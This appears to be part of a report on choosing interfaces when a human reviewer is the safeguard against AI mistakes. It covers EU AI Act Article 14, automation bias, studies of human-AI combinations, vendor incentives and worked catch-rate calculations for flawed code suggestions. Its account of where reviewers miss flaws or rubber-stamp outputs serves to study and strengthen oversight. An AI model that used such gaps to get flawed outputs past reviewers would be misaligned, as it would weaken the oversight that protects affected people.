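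Such a review takes a lot of work when flaws are rare. Detecting a fall in flawed accepted suggestions from 4% to 3% would require about 5,300 reviews per version, by the sample-size formula for comparing catch rates, even if every suggestion were independent. That is about 440 hours at five minutes per review. A fall from 4% to 2% would need about 1,140 reviews, or 95 hours. A company can reduce the work by running automated tests and security scanners on every accepted suggestion, then sampling more heavily from those they flag. It still has to review some unflagged suggestions, because users and scanners may have missed the same flaws.

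## Choosing an interface when a person is the safeguard

Many organisations rely on a person to stop an AI system's mistakes before they do harm. For example, a radiologist confirms a diagnosis, a manager signs off the rejection of a job application, or a programmer approves an agent's command. These approvals show that a person was involved in each decision, but not how many mistakes they caught.

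*Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes three things that human oversight can achieve. In a handover, the person takes control when the AI fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, the person spots faulty outputs and decides whether to override them. Synergy, the most demanding, requires the person to override wrong outputs and keep right ones so reliably that the person and the AI together outperform either alone.

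### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs the knowledge to recognise a flaw, the time to look for it, the information to check it and the authority to reject the output. An interface mainly supplies information, and it can't make up for a lack of the other three.

Knowledge alone is not enough for a reviewer to catch an AI's mistakes reliably. The European Data Protection Supervisor's report *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly among radiologists at every level of experience. Reviewers also need time, and one who has 1,000 suggestions to check in an eight-hour day has less than 29 seconds for each.

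People may also lack the authority to override a system in practice, even if the rules grant it. The EDPS report notes that some hesitate because they fear the consequences if the system turns out to have been right. Others are never given the authority, as with the external advisory group to Ofqual, the UK exams regulator. In 2020 Ofqual used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and the group could not change it.

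A display can undermine review even when the reviewer has all the information. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, describes a recruitment tool that scores each candidate red, amber or green and also shows the candidate's answers. Managers are trained to review every score, but they concentrate on green candidates and only glance at red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as fully automated decisions because nobody meaningfully considered whether the score was right. The colours drew attention to the most promising candidates and away from the red ones, where the most harmful mistakes, wrongful rejections, were.

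### Article 14 and official guidance

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems, including their interface tools, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to:

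- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse an output
- stop the system safely

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

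These rules do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that legislators wanted companies to have the necessary standards and guidelines first.

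The AI Act requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias, but does not directly require them to reduce it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, see a considerable risk that providers will treat this as a duty to display a notice. A notice would probably achieve little, since people in earlier experiments who learned that an AI was overconfident did not become significantly more accurate. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the law should demand more, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective.

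*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the article into questions for companies, such as whether the interface offers alternatives instead of a single prediction, what confidence scores it shows and whether more than one person reviews each case. A company could answer all of these well and still miss most flaws, because showing alternatives and confidence scores had mixed results in experiments.

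AI agents are harder to fit into this framework. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that Article 14 assumes a kind of control that is hard to establish over agents in practice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs can't reliably catch agents' errors, so people have to assess actions while the agent is running. But people often approve dangerous actions at that stage too, so earlier review is not enough by itself.

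The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) gives EU institutions more practical guidance for assessing their own oversight. The table groups some of its recommendations by what the reviewer needs and adds a way to test each one.

| Need | Recommended measures | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Relevant expertise and training on known failures | Catch rate on seeded flaws that resemble those failures |
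| Time | A maximum workload per shift and no other tasks during review | Catch rate early and late in a shift |
| Information | Plain-language reasons and confidence scores | Catch rate and false rejection rate with and without them |
| Authority | Written power to override decisions and halt the system without reprisal | How often reviewers let through an output that they privately consider wrong |

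The checklist also recommends planting anomalies regularly, if this harms nobody, and recording how accurately and quickly people respond. The performance measures it suggests include the error detection rate and the frequency of overrides. The error detection rate is far more useful, because a reviewer can override often and still pick the wrong cases. The EDPS adds that a system that needs frequent intervention to avoid harm should be fixed before it goes into production.

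### Green's objection and the case for testing

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Some only restricted decisions made solely by an algorithm, a rule an organisation can satisfy by having a person approve the algorithm's decisions without reviewing them. Others relied on human discretion or required "meaningful" human input. None required anyone to test before deployment whether people could oversee the algorithm effectively.

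Green's first objection is that people usually can't catch an algorithm's errors. They often follow wrong advice, and their overrides don't reliably improve decisions. In several parts of the United States, for example, judges frequently overrode an algorithm's recommendations to release defendants, which led to more detention. The second objection is that if people can't catch the errors, requiring oversight makes a flawed system look safe and lets those responsible for it blame the reviewer.

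Green's example is the 2020 case of a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after a mistaken facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers' investigation, even though the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but they had not chosen the system.

Some flaws in suggestions are much easier to spot than to avoid, such as a path that runs through the wall of a maze or code that fails a test, so the claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too broad to apply to all suggestions. Green argues that judging a prediction is harder than making one, which is plausible for a forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend, since the answer isn't in the file. In the experiments on approval prompts, catch rates ranged from about 14% among the 1,053 testers to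 76% with the most detailed prompts, so an organisation can't assume a particular catch rate.

Green proposes testing oversight before relying on it. Developers would first study how lay people use the algorithm, then how practitioners do. An agency could adopt the algorithm only if the results suggested that people could oversee it and that it improved their decisions. The agency would also have to publish its case, win public approval and keep monitoring afterwards.

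In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare checklists with tests of human oversight. An auditor can quickly confirm that a stop button exists or that staff have received training, but neither fact shows that anyone will notice an error. A test would measure whether overseers detect bad outputs and override them correctly while monitoring the system for a set period. Testing takes time and expertise in research with people, and the results may not carry over to another workplace, model or team. Small businesses might struggle to afford it. Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist first and adding a test if the result is unclear. Where a missed flaw could seriously hurt someone, it would be safer to test even when the checklist shows no problems.

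Some errors have no agreed answer to test against. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system that invites four of ten male candidates and three of ten female candidates. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's fairness threshold of 80%. But inviting one more woman would close the gap, and the employer may reasonably judge the process fair. A test can measure whether reviewers notice the gap, but people have to decide separately whether it counts as a flaw.

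Testing also does not answer one of Green's objections. A system with an unjust purpose, such as one that expands surveillance unacceptably, would be unjustified even if a reviewer caught every error. Someone has to decide whether to use the system at all before choosing its interface.

### When a person improves on the AI

If the AI makes fewer mistakes than the reviewer, the reviewer's corrections may do more harm than good. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports differences in performance in standard deviations (Hedges' g).

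On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Two tasks from one of the experiments show the pattern. The AI was right 73% of the time on both.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
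|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgement. This is a problem for oversight because organisations often adopt an AI system for tasks where it outperforms their staff. However, average accuracy counts every error equally, so a reviewer who lowers it can still be worth having if they stop the most harmful errors.

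Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated their earlier analysis in October 2026. In *AutoAnalysis*, they used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, which yielded 1,955 results. Almost none of these papers were in the earlier analysis, but the pattern was similar. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). Only 171 results allowed the second comparison, because most experiments had not measured the AI alone.

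The update gives less support to the hopeful finding from 2024, because where people were stronger than the AI, working with it did not improve their performance much. Explanations and dividing the work were both associated with larger gains over people alone, although neither had made a significant difference in the earlier analysis. Dividing the work was also associated with better results compared with the stronger of the two working alone. These comparisons are exploratory, and the researchers checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage of the automated process. Still, the results are a reason to test designs in which software and people do different parts of the review, instead of both judging every case.

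### Who chooses the interface

The company that sells an AI system usually designs the screen and its default settings. The organisation that uses it chooses the staff, their workload and often which features to switch on. Article 14 places its duties on the seller, and Article 26(2) requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias depends on the choices of both, so neither can prevent it alone.

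A vendor benefits when customers accept suggestions, because frequent acceptance makes a product look useful and some vendors train their models on what customers accept. But most of the harm from a missed flaw falls on the reviewer's employer or the person whose scan or application is under review. This difference can lead a well-meaning team to choose the worse design, though it doesn't prove that any vendor encourages careless acceptance.

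Suppose a vendor compares two code editors on the programmer's 1,000 suggestions, 50 of them flawed. With the first, users catch 40% of the flaws and reject 10% of the sound suggestions. The second shows failing tests beside the code, and users catch 64% of the flaws while still rejecting 10% of the sound suggestions. The second is better for the customer, but its acceptance rate is lower, at 87.3% compared with 88.5%. A vendor that chooses by acceptance rate will therefore pick the first editor, even though users catch 12 more flaws with the second.

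Laux and Ruschemeier warn that the law could create the opposite problem, because providers might comply with Article 14 by encouraging people to reject too many outputs, for example by displaying doubts about every one. The needless rejections would then harm the customer and the people affected. Neither the desire for sales nor legal caution gives a vendor a direct reason to help reviewers tell sound outputs from flawed ones.

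Technical standards could set a common requirement, but Laux and Ruschemeier note that industry interests may capture the process of writing them. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (November 2026) called for more openness about how the EU's AI standards are made.

In the contract, buyers can ask for the catch rate and false rejection rate on an agreed set of flaws, the right to plant their own flaws, access to the logs, and control over default settings. Someone whose bonus or budget does not depend on adoption should run the tests. This applies inside a company too, since a manager who has promised faster work has much the same interest in acceptance as a vendor.

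### A procedure for choosing

1. Decide how many flaws the organisation can tolerate. The number that get through is the number of suggestions × the flaw rate × (1 − the catch rate).
2. Sort suggestions by the harm that a flaw would do and whether anyone could undo it. A wrong variable name and a deleted customer database need different interfaces.
3. Estimate the flaw rate from a random sample that experts have checked carefully.
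4. Have the actual reviewers try a quick check and a thorough one. Record the time, catch rate and false rejection rate for each.
5. If software will flag doubtful suggestions, measure what share of all flaws it flags.
6. Compare the designs on total cost, which is the reviewing time plus the harm from missed flaws and needless rejections. Repeat the measurements when the model, the flagging software or the staff change.

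The first step can rule out human review as the main safeguard. If 50 of every 1,000 suggestions are flawed and the organisation can tolerate only five getting through, reviewers have to catch 90% of the flaws. If they catch only 40%, the share of suggestions that are flawed would have to fall from 5% to about 0.8%. The organisation may find it easier to improve the model than to find reviewers who catch 90%.

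The table gives a starting point for the designs to test.

| Situation | Design to test first |
|---|---|
| Flaws are cheap to fix and easy to undo | Inline suggestions with automated tests afterwards |
| Flaws are costly, but evidence makes them quick to check | Review of every suggestion, with the evidence beside it |
| Flaws are costly and slow to check, and software can find most of them | Thorough review of flagged suggestions and a random sample of the rest |
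| A single flaw could do irreversible harm | Automatic limits on what the system can do, with human review as an extra layer |
| The reviewer can't recognise the flaws | A more qualified reviewer, or a different safeguard |

Designers can add forced deliberation to any of these interfaces, but it takes time and people may abandon it, so it is best used where flaws are likely or harmful.

### Fifty flaws in 1,000 suggestions

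Suppose a team has to review the programmer's 1,000 suggestions, 50 of them flawed. It can spend 30 seconds on every suggestion, or three minutes on each of 100 that software has flagged. The longer review gives people time to run the code, so they catch 80% of the flaws in the suggestions they review instead of 40%. The last column shows the results if the software flags suggestions at random.

| | Quick look at everything | Careful review, useful flags | Careful review, random flags |
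|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions reviewed | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Total time | 500 minutes | 300 minutes | 300 minutes |
| Flaws among those reviewed | 50 | 35 | 5 |
| Flaws caught | 20 | 28 | 4 |
| Flaws let through | 30 | 22 | 46 |
| Time per flaw caught | 25 minutes | about 11 minutes | 75 minutes |

When the flags are useful, reviewers doing the careful review catch eight more flaws than those doing the quick look, in 200 fewer minutes. They probably also reject fewer sound suggestions. If reviewers reject 10% of the sound suggestions they see, they reject 95 in the quick look and only six or seven in the careful review.

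The advantage depends on both the software and the reviewers. The careful review catches more flaws than the quick look only if

share of flaws flagged × catch rate on flagged suggestions > 40%

If reviewers catch 80% of the flagged flaws, the software has to flag at least half of all flaws to match the quick look. If less skilled reviewers catch only 50%, it has to flag at least 80%. Those reviewers would catch about 18 of the 35 flagged flaws in the example, fewer than with the quick look, though in less time.

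Whether either review is worthwhile depends on how long a missed flaw takes to repair later. If each missed flaw takes less than about 11 minutes to repair, skipping review takes the least time overall. Above that, the careful review with useful flags takes the least time. The careful review with random flags is never the best choice, because it beats no review only when a repair takes more than 75 minutes, and the quick look is already worthwhile above 25 minutes.

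The team could spend the 200 minutes it saves on the 900 unflagged suggestions, which contain the other 15 flaws. A 30-second look at 400 of them would catch about three more. A three-minute review of 66 chosen at random would catch only about one, but repeating it across batches would help the team estimate how many flaws the software misses. One batch isn't enough, because if the unflagged suggestions contained 45 flaws instead of 15, reviewers would find about three instead of one, and chance could easily explain that difference. Over ten batches, they would find about 26 instead of nine.

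A second reviewer is another option. If two people independently and quickly checked every suggestion, and either could reject it, they would catch 32 flaws, but this would take 1,000 minutes and raise false rejections from 10% to 19%. If both carefully checked only the flagged suggestions, they would catch about 34 flaws in 600 minutes. One careful reviewer would catch as many in half the time if the software flagged 42 flaws instead of 35. In practice, two people tend to miss some of the same flaws, so the gain from a second reviewer would be smaller than these figures.

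Even the careful review with useful flags lets 22 flaws through. The team can fix layout errors later, but if a flaw could delete a customer database, the team should remove the system's permission to delete it, whichever type of review they choose.
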